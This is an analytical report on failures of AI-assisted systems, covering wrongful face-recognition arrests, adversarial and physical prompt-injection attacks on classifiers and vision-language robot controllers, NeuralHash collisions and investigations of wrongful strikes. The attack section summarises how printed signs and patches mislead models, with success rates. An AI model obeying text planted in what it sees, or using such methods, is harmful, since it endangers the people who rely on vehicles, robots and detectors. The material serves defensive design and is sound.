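The ACLU keeps the most widely cited count of wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States. Yu and Wessler named 14 people in April 2026, most of them black. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (ACLU, 2026) put the number at 15 in June, shortly after reports about Jalil Richardson of North Carolina. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had arrested Richardson after an "85% match" and a line-up, and he spent nearly three months in jail. According to Dillon's complaint, Richardson was at work 400 miles away at the time of the crime.

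Fifteen is a minimum. Dillon's own lawyers put the figure at more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4Jax (2026). The April list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose Kentucky case led to an important ruling later that year. It also leaves out a man named Perryman, who sued over face recognition in Minnesota and, according to the ACLU of Minnesota, settled with Hennepin County for $10,000. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described the arrest of a Jacksonville man, referred to as "Nick". Without his real name, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a list already includes him.

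Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case was not reported until April 2026. Some people may never learn that a face recognition search led to their arrest. Randal Quran Reid was arrested in Georgia over a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Fortune (2023) reports his allegation that the detective's affidavit cited a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition.

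Disputed convictions are even harder to count. Willie Allen Lynch said a FACES search had wrongly linked him to a drug sale in Jacksonville in 2015, but the court did not give him enough information about the system to challenge it. The ACLU's April list does not include him.

None of these figures is an error rate. Calculating one would require the number of arrests that followed a search and an independent way to find out how many of the people arrested were innocent.

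### The case for face searches as leads

Police value these searches because they can produce a name when investigators have only a face. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states in a model policy that the technology improves investigations and public safety. A candidate with a 40% chance of being the culprit is a lead well worth investigating, since a randomly chosen Florida resident has less than a one in ten million chance. If the lead is wrong, a few phone calls may be enough to rule the person out, with little harm to anyone.

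A face search can lead police to other evidence, as it did in a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio. In February 2024 someone robbed and fatally shot a man, and the security footage was too unclear for police to identify the attacker. A later face search pointed to a man named Tolbert. Police searched his home and found a gun that they say was the murder weapon, according to Biometric Update. If tests tied the gun to the shooting, that would be strong evidence of a kind that a mistaken match to a lookalike could not produce.

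Neither a single case nor a count of leads can show how often searches solve crimes. A police force can get more leads by lowering the threshold, even if every extra candidate is innocent. A better measure would be the share of searches that led to charges backed by independent evidence. To find out how many of those crimes police would have solved without the search, a force could delay the search by a few weeks for a random half of its unidentified suspects and compare the two groups.

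The Cleveland case also shows why police should disclose a search. They had not told the judge who issued the warrant about it, and a trial judge later ruled the evidence from Tolbert's home inadmissible for that reason. Prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself to justify an arrest or a search. The comparison is useful because police already know to check such tips by looking for something the informant could not have made up.

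### Rules on corroboration

The usual rule is that a search result is only a lead. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy states that a result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause, the standard of evidence US police must meet to arrest someone. A similar rule from April 2022 in Jacksonville Beach required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search.

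Dillon's lawyers argue that the Jacksonville Beach rule made the mistake easy to make, because an officer could reasonably take a line-up to be the agency's own determination. Their argument has some merit, since the rule required officers to have more evidence but did not specify what kind.

Detroit closed this gap in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams. Police had held him overnight before showing him the security images that supposedly matched him (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*). Under the settlement, officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law. These rules would have blocked the warrant for Dillon unless O'Connell had found other evidence. They could still fail if an officer adds a detail that fits thousands of people, such as a similar build.

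In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence. Osorio had spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

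The judge has not decided whether Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, is liable. At this point in a lawsuit, a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true and asks whether it would amount to a violation. A trial court's ruling also does not bind judges elsewhere, though it makes it harder for other officers to claim that nobody had warned them.

The Kentucky ruling would be of limited help to Dillon because O'Connell can argue that the manager's identification was corroboration. The quoted passage leaves open whether an identification from a line-up built from a search result counts as corroboration. Courts will have to settle this separately, and until they do, a police force that wants to avoid wrongful arrests needs a stricter rule than the ruling requires.

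### A checklist for approving an arrest

A supervisor who has not worked on the case can ask these questions before an officer requests a warrant.

1. **Was the image good enough?** The officer should search with the original file, and a trained examiner should record its resolution, lighting and angle. If the image is too poor, the result should not be used even as a lead.
2. **What else did the search return?** The file should contain the software version, the full list of candidates and their scores. Nobody should describe a score as a percentage match or a probability.
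3. **What links this person to the crime apart from their appearance?** At least one piece of evidence should be unlikely if the person were an innocent lookalike. A line-up or an officer's own comparison of the photos does not qualify.
4. **Could the person have been there?** The officer should check where the person lives and works, look for records of their movements, and follow up any alibi they offer.
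5. **Does the rest of the body fit?** Height, build, scars, tattoos and pregnancy can rule someone out in minutes.
6. **What points the other way?** The warrant application should disclose the search, the quality of the image, every check that found nothing, and any statement that conflicts with the theory.
7. **Would a milder step work?** If the person is willing to cooperate and poses no immediate danger, officers can arrange an interview before deciding on an arrest.
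8. **Who can stop the arrest?** The arresting officers should have the phone number of someone who knows the evidence and can suspend the warrant if the person at the door does not fit.

In an emergency, some of these checks may have to wait. If police believe a suspect is about to hurt someone, they can watch the suspect or warn the likely victim while a colleague looks for independent evidence. Dillon's arrest was not an emergency, since the officer waited more than seven months to ask for the warrant.

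## Protecting the system against deliberate triggering and evasion

The checks described so far guard against accidental mistakes, but some people may want the system to make a mistake. They could deliberately trigger it against an innocent target, for example to get armed police sent to a classmate, or evade it to keep it from acting on a real target, such as by hiding a gun from a camera.

### Why ordinary error rates set no limit

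An attacker can cause errors more often than a classifier's measured error rate by deliberately creating a distribution shift towards its mistakes. The measured rate is an average over cases that nobody chose. The school camera has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, so an attacker with a copy of the software who tried 1,000 random images a second would find one that triggers a false alarm after about 100 seconds on average. If the attacker can recreate that image in front of the camera, it may cause an alarm every time, while the rate for everyone else stays the same.

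Deliberate evasion can also lower the detector's sensitivity. Suppose half the people who bring guns to the school know a way of carrying them that the detector always misses. Its sensitivity then falls from 90% to 45%, and the loss from missed guns over 50 school days rises from 10 to 55. Deliberate triggering does less harm in this example, because a prankster who causes one false armed response a week adds only 10 to the loss.

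Lowering the threshold helps against evasion but makes deliberate triggering easier. If a disguised gun scores 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would catch it, but a prankster would then need a fake that scores only 0.5.

### How attackers mislead a classifier

One way to deceive a classifier is to alter an object it sees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, describes a patterned umbrella that makes a camera drone fly closer to the person it is following. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) develops printed patterns that hide people from surveillance software, although the researchers tested them on a flat screen, not on clothing.

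An attacker can also send false signals to the sensor, such as laser pulses that make a distance sensor register an object that isn't there. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank or a replica pistol, works without interfering with the sensor. Better shape recognition would not help against a decoy, because the classifier may already identify its shape correctly.

A newer method uses misleading text against vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. It works because these models can read a sign and treat it as an instruction.

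### Results on real cars and robots

Attacks that succeed in the laboratory often fail on commercial products. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed patches on traffic signs misled an academic model in close to 80% of physical tests when the attacker knew the model's details, though the success rate fell with distance.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models without knowing how their software worked. They drove past altered signs at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, 28 failed on all three drives. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar models.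 However, with only three drives per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail on all three in one test out of eight.

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for a second, even if it then disappeared for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, it hides a sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. But memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the car without it also resisted every attack.

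Fake signs have often triggered false readings in commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this by driving cars past fake signs ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. The test counted what appeared on the display, so it does not show that the car would have braked.

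Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading text on a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. The correct command was to stop, but a printed sign told the car to proceed. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, under varied lighting and from different positions. They also tested other tasks, on images they had not used to design the signs. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the error the attacker wanted.

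| Task | Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Physical robot | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign beside it | Physical robot | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |
| Choose a safe roof for a drone | Images only | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Find a police car from the air | Images only | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
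| Choose a driving manoeuvre | Images only | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

In a flight simulator, a drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to a dangerous roof in 92% of runs. Nobody tested this with a real drone. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

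*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% for all the models in its real-world tests. The injected text had to be larger to work from further away, but the viewing angle made little difference. Tests that skip the camera can exaggerate the danger. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports tests that fed the text directly to the model, and it describes their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera system would misread some signs.

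Models also differ in whether they act on text they read. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) placed misleading notes in front of models that controlled a sorting task. The models almost never followed a note without mentioning it in their reasoning, but they often mentioned a note and ignored it. A designer therefore has to test the exact model in use. An ordinary gun detector cannot read, so a school that added a vision-language model as a second check would also add a new weakness.

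### Apple's plan to report accounts

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to its iCloud service. Apple (2021) described the process in a design document:

1. The phone turns each photo into a NeuralHash, a short code meant to stay the same if someone resizes or crops the photo.
2. The phone compares the code with an encrypted database of codes from known abuse images, without learning the result.
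3. Apple's servers can open the matches only once an account has about 30 of them.
4. A second, independent hash checks low-resolution copies of the matching photos.
5. Human reviewers look at the copies. If they confirm abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the user to a child-safety organisation, which works with the police.

Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with the database and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and claimed that a threshold of 30 matches would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

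The document gives no formula. The simplest calculation assumes that every photo has the same chance p of a false match, independently of the others. The number of false matches among n photos then follows a binomial distribution:

P(30 or more) = the sum, from k = 30 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos out of n. If p is one in a million, an account with a million photos has one false match on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 10^33. The chance reaches one in a trillion at about 5.8 million photos. Apple's claim holds easily if the assumptions are correct. Apple said it had allowed for a library larger than any real one.

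The assumption that photos match independently is the weak one, because people often take many photos of the same scene. Suppose the million photos consist of bursts of 30 near-copies, and either all the photos in a burst match or none do. The chance that at least one burst matches is then about 3%. The system could avoid this particular problem by counting each set of near-copies only once.

The chance of a false match may also vary between kinds of photo. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos. Later evidence supports the concern. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports 12 cases among 202,599 celebrity portraits in which clearly different pictures had the same NeuralHash, and none in an equally large set of images without people. Apple reproduced the results.

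The 12 cases come from about 20 billion possible pairs, a rate of 1 in 1.7 billion. If Apple's database held a million similar portraits, about 1 in 1,700 new portraits would match an image in it by accident. Someone with 34,000 such portraits would have 20 false matches on average and a 2% chance of reaching 30. The real risk is probably far lower, because Apple's test used the actual abuse database and found only three false matches in 100 million photos. But the gap between 2% and the claimed one in a trillion shows how much the claim depends on which photos people have.

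### What the artificial matches changed

On August 18, 2021, a developer published a working copy of NeuralHash extracted from Apple's software, and another user soon produced two different images with the same code, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues then tried to make each of 10,000 ordinary images match a code in a stand-in database made from dog photos. They succeeded with 91% of them, often with changes that were hard to see.

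The binomial calculation does not apply to images altered to match the database. An attacker can check each image before sending it, so 30 images produce 30 matches. The threshold then only determines how many images the attacker has to prepare and get into the victim's account. The attacker also needs codes from the real database. Apple encrypted them, but Struppek and colleagues argue that governments and some others could obtain them.

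Apple replied that the published version was not the final one, and that a second private hash and human reviewers would catch artificial matches. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have the same weakness. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with useless images.

Apple's reply to the concern about framing users was fairly strong. An image built to fool one hash is unlikely to fool another that the attacker has never seen. Roboflow ran a published artificial match through a different image model, which told the two pictures apart. A reviewer would also normally see that the picture was harmless. The reviewers' judgement matters most for innocent pictures that resemble abuse, and Apple later noted that scanning on other platforms had caught parents for sharing ordinary photos of their babies. None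 of the layers would protect a user if an attacker planted real abuse images in their account, because every check would correctly confirm the images.

The extra layers also do nothing against evasion. Struppek and colleagues showed that small changes can stop an image from matching, and an image that does not match never reaches the later checks. Anyone with fewer than about 30 matching images would also escape detection. Looser matching would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured this for PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that many companies use. Loosening its threshold from 150 to 175 reduced the share of near-identical portraits it missed from 24% to 18%, but raised the number of false matches among the portraits from 1 to 32.

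Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a letter explaining the decision, the company wrote that scanning everyone's photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to surveillance of political or religious content. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reproduces the letter in full, and it does not mention artificial matches. Dropping the plan left known abuse images on iCloud harder to find. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over such images and said that lawmakers should protect children instead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

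### Defences and their costs

A pattern that fools a camera does not affect a metal detector, so an attacker who must fool both needs a different method for each. If the system acts only when both sensors detect a target, an attacker must fool both to trigger it falsely but only one to evade it. If either sensor alone can trigger the action, the reverse is true. The designer should choose between these rules according to which attack would do more harm.

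Plausibility checks compare an alarm with other information the system has. For example, a car could reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, but it might then ignore a genuine limit posted at an accident. A vehicle that ignored all text would be safe from misleading signs, but Burbano and colleagues point out that it could not follow a road worker's sign. Checks that track an object over time also delay the action.

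Secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare, which may be one reason most of the attacks on commercial cars failed. But secrecy is hard to maintain for software on millions of phones, as Apple discovered. A private hash on a company's own servers is easier to protect, though it may still leak. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked PhotoDNA code and found false matches without knowing how the algorithm worked. Secrecy also keeps independent testers from finding misses and false alarms before the system goes live, so the designer should give them access under a confidentiality agreement.

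In adversarial training, developers add examples of attacks to the training data. This works best against attacks similar to those examples, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. If it reduced the school camera's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the extra missed guns would add 5 to the loss over 50 school days. Burbano and colleagues did not test whether adversarial training would protect against misleading signs.

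A limit on how often the system can act automatically caps the harm from deliberate triggering. If the school allows one automatic armed response a day, a prankster can cause at most one a day. But an attacker could use up the limit with a decoy and then bring a real gun. Once the system reaches the limit, it should send further alarms to a person rather than discard them, although this delays the response.

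The system can also switch to a safe state when it detects a possible attack, but attack detectors make mistakes too. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested a method that adds randomised patterns to an image and checks whether an attacker's patch disturbs them. In physical tests, the method missed some attacks and reported others that did not exist. If such a method wrongly flagged 1 sighting in 100,000, the school camera would enter its safe state twice a day. If the camera stopped responding to guns for ten minutes each time, that would be about 4% of an eight-hour day.

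An attacker can cause the same interruption on purpose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes attacks that keep a robot stopped with false but plausible warnings. At the school, the safe state should suspend only automatic calls to the police, so that staff still see every alarm and can call them themselves. An air-defence battery has no equally safe choice, because an enemy who could make it hold fire could get a missile past it.

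## Investigating an action that turned out to be wrong

After a wrongful strike, shock or arrest, an investigator should save the evidence and reconstruct the events before assigning causes, even though people usually want to know at once whether the machine or a person was to blame. Several stages led to the action, and more than one may have failed.

### A procedure

1. Save the logs and raw sensor data, the databases the system drew on, the contents of each screen, and the radio and phone traffic. Do this before anyone installs an update or retrains the classifier, and give a copy to someone who neither sold nor operated the system.
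2. Interview the people involved separately, before they see the logs or hear each other's accounts.
3. Put all the records on one clock. Two devices may disagree by a minute, so look for an event that both recorded, such as a missile launch, and line them up on it.
4. For each stage, write down what information it had, when the information arrived and what the stage passed on. Leave out anything that people learned only later.
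5. Ask whether each stage was wrong and, as a separate question, whether it could have stopped the action.
6. Run the saved data through the same software again, then change one input at a time.

The stages in step 5 include the input databases, the classifier, its reviewers, the displays, the communications and the abort. A stage can be right and still fail to stop the action, as happened when the reviewers at Kenwood High School cancelled the alert. A stage can be wrong without affecting the outcome if nobody used its output.

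The replay in step 6 helps locate the fault. If the software repeats the mistake, the fault is in the classifier or its inputs. If it gives the right answer, the investigator should look at what happened to that answer afterwards. A replay cannot reproduce the decisions people made, because they would now know how the case ended.

A system can take a wrong action even when nothing is broken. In the school-camera example, a detector and a second check that both perform as specified still send armed officers to about five false alarms in 50 school days. An investigator who examines one of these will find that the detector and the check both erred, but repairing them would be pointless because the designers accepted that error rate. Sending officers to twelve or more false alarms in 50 days would suggest a fault, since that would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

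### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's memories with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, and the two differed on the most important facts.

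| | Crew's reports | Ship's recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 7,800 feet | About 12,000 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending towards the ship | Climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification signal | A code associated with F-14s | A civilian code |

Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort its data. A captain who had relied only on that data might not have fired. This is the opposite of automation bias. It differs from the USS Gettysburg case, in which some of the equipment was faulty.

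Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had no good reason to doubt the several witnesses who remembered a descending aircraft. But the tapes recorded the data inside the system, whereas the crew's reports depended on how they accessed those data. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small numerical display and work out whether it was rising or falling, while the captain had less than four minutes to decide.

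*Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) describes another possible source of the error. The combat system changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number then went to a different aircraft. Anyone who looked up the old number could have received correct data about the wrong plane. This would explain how a competent operator could report a descent, though it cannot explain every mistaken report.

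The military identification code probably had a similar origin. The inquiry thought that an operator had left the ship's interrogator pointed at the airport, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner could not receive the radio warnings sent on the military distress frequency, and those sent on the civilian frequency did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

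*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that investigations of the shootdown blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That explanation is accurate but incomplete. It suggests retraining the crew, but the display and the reuse of track numbers would have misled the next crew too. Fogarty's inquiry did recommend changing the displays to show altitude.

### Flight PS752

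Early on January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. For three days it denied shooting down the plane, then admitted it.

In its final report (2021), Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the error to the unit's radar. The crew had not properly realigned the unit after moving it, so the radar's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator classified it as a threat and tried to report it, but the message did not reach the command centre. The operator then fired without the approval that the rules required.

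On this account, the misalignment was the first error, but it did not have to lead to a launch. Without approval, the operator should not have fired, whatever the radar showed. Having the launcher enforce such a rule is safer than relying on the operator to remember it under stress.

The misalignment also raises the question of when it began. Other airliners had left Tehran that morning. If the unit was already misaligned when they passed, its radar should have shown them on routes that airliners do not fly, which would have been a warning. Only the unit's logs could show whether this happened.

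Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, did not accept the report as a full explanation. Its Transportation Safety Board objected that the report described what had happened but not why. A separate Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. The team criticised Iran for blaming a few low-ranking people and held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners during a military alert.

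The airliner's flight recorders survived, and specialists read them in France. The recorders had recorded the aircraft's flight but not what the missile crew saw or heard. Investigators could get that information only from the armed forces that had fired, so outsiders could judge whether the account was plausible without being able to check it.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and had once belonged to it. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings as of November 26, so most accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials.

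| Statement | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Missiles hit a working school and killed more than 150 people | Established by names, photographs and survivors |
| The missiles were American | Strongly supported by video, fragments and reports of a preliminary US inquiry |
| The attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base | Acknowledged by the United States, without accepting responsibility for the deaths |
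| US intelligence still listed the school as a military building | Reported from the preliminary inquiry |
| Officials ignored warnings to check old intelligence again | Reported by CNN from three unnamed sources |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Reported by Bloomberg from officials involved in the review; the manufacturer, Palantir, denies that its software was at fault |

The death toll has also changed. Early reports gave 165 or 168, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including 120 students. Airwars (2026), last updated on October 8, lists at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, including 123 children. Elsewhere the same record gives a minimum of 152, because Airwars had not found independent sources for some people on the prosecutor's list. The remaining differences are small and do not affect the question of cause.

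The first stage to examine is the database. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the base and given its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's label did not change. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

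A label needs a date because it becomes less reliable with age. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of military buildings change to civilian use each year. A label that was certainly right ten years ago then has an 18% chance of being wrong today. Anyone who treats it as certain will greatly underestimate the expected loss from a strike.

At least one person noticed the change. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that an analyst had made notes about the site as early as 2019. The analyst's system was not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who planned the strike. CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said instead that senior officials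 had ignored repeated warnings that the intelligence was years out of date.

Both reports could be true, but they point to different failures. If the warning never arrived, the remedy is to connect the two systems. That would not help if officials received a warning and went ahead, and investigators would have to find out who decided and why. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), a senator asked the Pentagon what procedures it has for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern, and why this target remained on the list.

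Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the launch. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets. One person could not have done that on the day, but a fixed building that has been on a list for years can be checked long before a war starts, when waiting does almost no harm.

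The abort stage is the least documented. Torpey and Airwars count at least two missiles, and Just Security counts three. A teacher who survived recalled less than a minute between the first two. But a Red Crescent doctor said that after the first impact the principal had moved students to a prayer room and called their parents, which would have taken longer. Someone may have had a chance to intervene if the gap was several minutes, but nobody could realistically have assessed the first hit in under a minute. The Navy's launch records should show how long the gap was.

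### What part AI played at Minab

Nobody has published evidence that a perception classifier mistook the school for a military building. The reported error was an outdated label that was correct when a person or an agency entered it. Maven's poor record of recognising objects in the field is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong in this strike.

The dispute is about the separate Maven Smart System, which helps staff select targets. According to Just Security, officials initially thought an AI error was unlikely. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that investigators nevertheless examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. According to the article, Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

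By September the emphasis had moved to how people used the platform. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, which may be a fair reading of its contracts. But if the officials are right, the staff believed the software was doing a check that it did not do, so they may have checked less themselves. Just Security suggests that Maven, even if it did not create the error, could have made it look as if confident analysis supported it.

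After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistent intelligence and for reasons to disqualify a target. These features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The change suggests that such a check was technically feasible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

An inquiry could test the competing accounts by running the target list through the version of Maven in use that day, once with the school's original label and once with a corrected one. It could also compare how long staff spent on each site before and after they adopted Maven. If they had approved equally old labels without Maven, it would be a mistake to blame Maven. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged,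 and that AI that merely copies current practice can speed up this kind of error.

The legal conclusions also differ. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and called its conduct reckless. Just Security's earlier analysis doubted that a mistake based on old data would meet the International Criminal Court's standard of intent, and considered a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. Part of the disagreement is about what officials knew, so evidence that they ignored warnings would be relevant to both conclusions.

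The Pentagon seems to have collected much of this evidence. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in July, lawmakers wrote that investigators had reportedly submitted their report in April. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, yet in March President Trump publicly blamed Iran. The lawmakers asked for the complete report and an unclassified version. Until an unclassified version is released, other users of the same databases and software cannot learn from the findings.

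### Injuries alleged after surgical navigation

For medical devices, the public often has many short reports but no full investigation. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software to it in 2021.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) examines what followed. In the roughly three years before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, at least ten of which described injured patients. In most of those cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.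 The reported injuries include a leak of fluid from around the brain and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, and no court has decided whether the TruDi system or its AI contributed to their injuries. One of the lawsuits alleges that the product was arguably safer before the company added AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies this. It told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

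Integra is right that the reports cannot prove the new software caused the injuries. Hospitals, manufacturers and patients file them without having to establish the cause, and the FDA does not verify each one. Surgeons sometimes injure an artery even without a navigation system. When they use one, the error may come from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, a sensor that has moved, or the surgeon's own judgement. Even if the system showed the wrong position, the new software may not have been the cause.

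Investigators also cannot calculate an injury rate from the reports. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but if surgeons used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. Ten injuries would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if surgeons had performed 10,000 operations, or 1 in 20,000 if they had performed 200,000. If hospitals reported only one injury in ten, both rates would be ten times higher. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

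But a sharp rise is a good reason to investigate. Integra's statement that there is no credible evidence of a causal link does not show that the software is safe, because nobody has published a study that could have found such a link. A manufacturer could compare the error in instrument position with the AI feature on and off, using saved data from the same operations. It could also publish how many operations used each software version. For a single injury, the investigator would need the scan, the recorded instrument positions and the image the surgeon saw.

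### Blame and the records an inquiry needs

In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. A computer could have misclassified them, as many people might assume given Patriot's history in Iraq, but a failed transponder, a lost message or a pilot's mistake could have led to the same result. Nobody can tell these causes apart from the wreckage and the outcome alone.

An investigator can test a claim about blame by imagining that the blamed part had been perfect. On the Vincennes, a perfect radar would have made no difference because the recorded track was already correct, though a better display might have helped. At Minab, a perfect image classifier would have prevented the strike only if someone had run it on recent images and the result could have led to the school's removal from the list. If replacing any one of several parts would have prevented the action, no single part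 was "the cause". The investigator should then recommend the repairs that would prevent the most future errors, which may not be the ones that would most clearly have prevented this one.

A system can support this kind of inquiry only if it has kept the right records from the start.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, scores, threshold and software version | Did the classifier misread what it received? |
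| Source and date of every database entry, and of each later check | Was the label still current? |
| Alignment and self-test results for each sensor | Was the sensor working? |
| Contents of each screen, including changes to track numbers | Did the operator see the correct information? |
| Warnings, with the time each recipient opened them | Did a warning get lost, or did someone reject it? |
| Approvals, with the evidence each person opened | Was there a real review? |
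| Voice traffic, launch times and abort orders on one clock | Could anyone still have stopped the action? |
| Number of uses, including those without incident | How often does this happen? |

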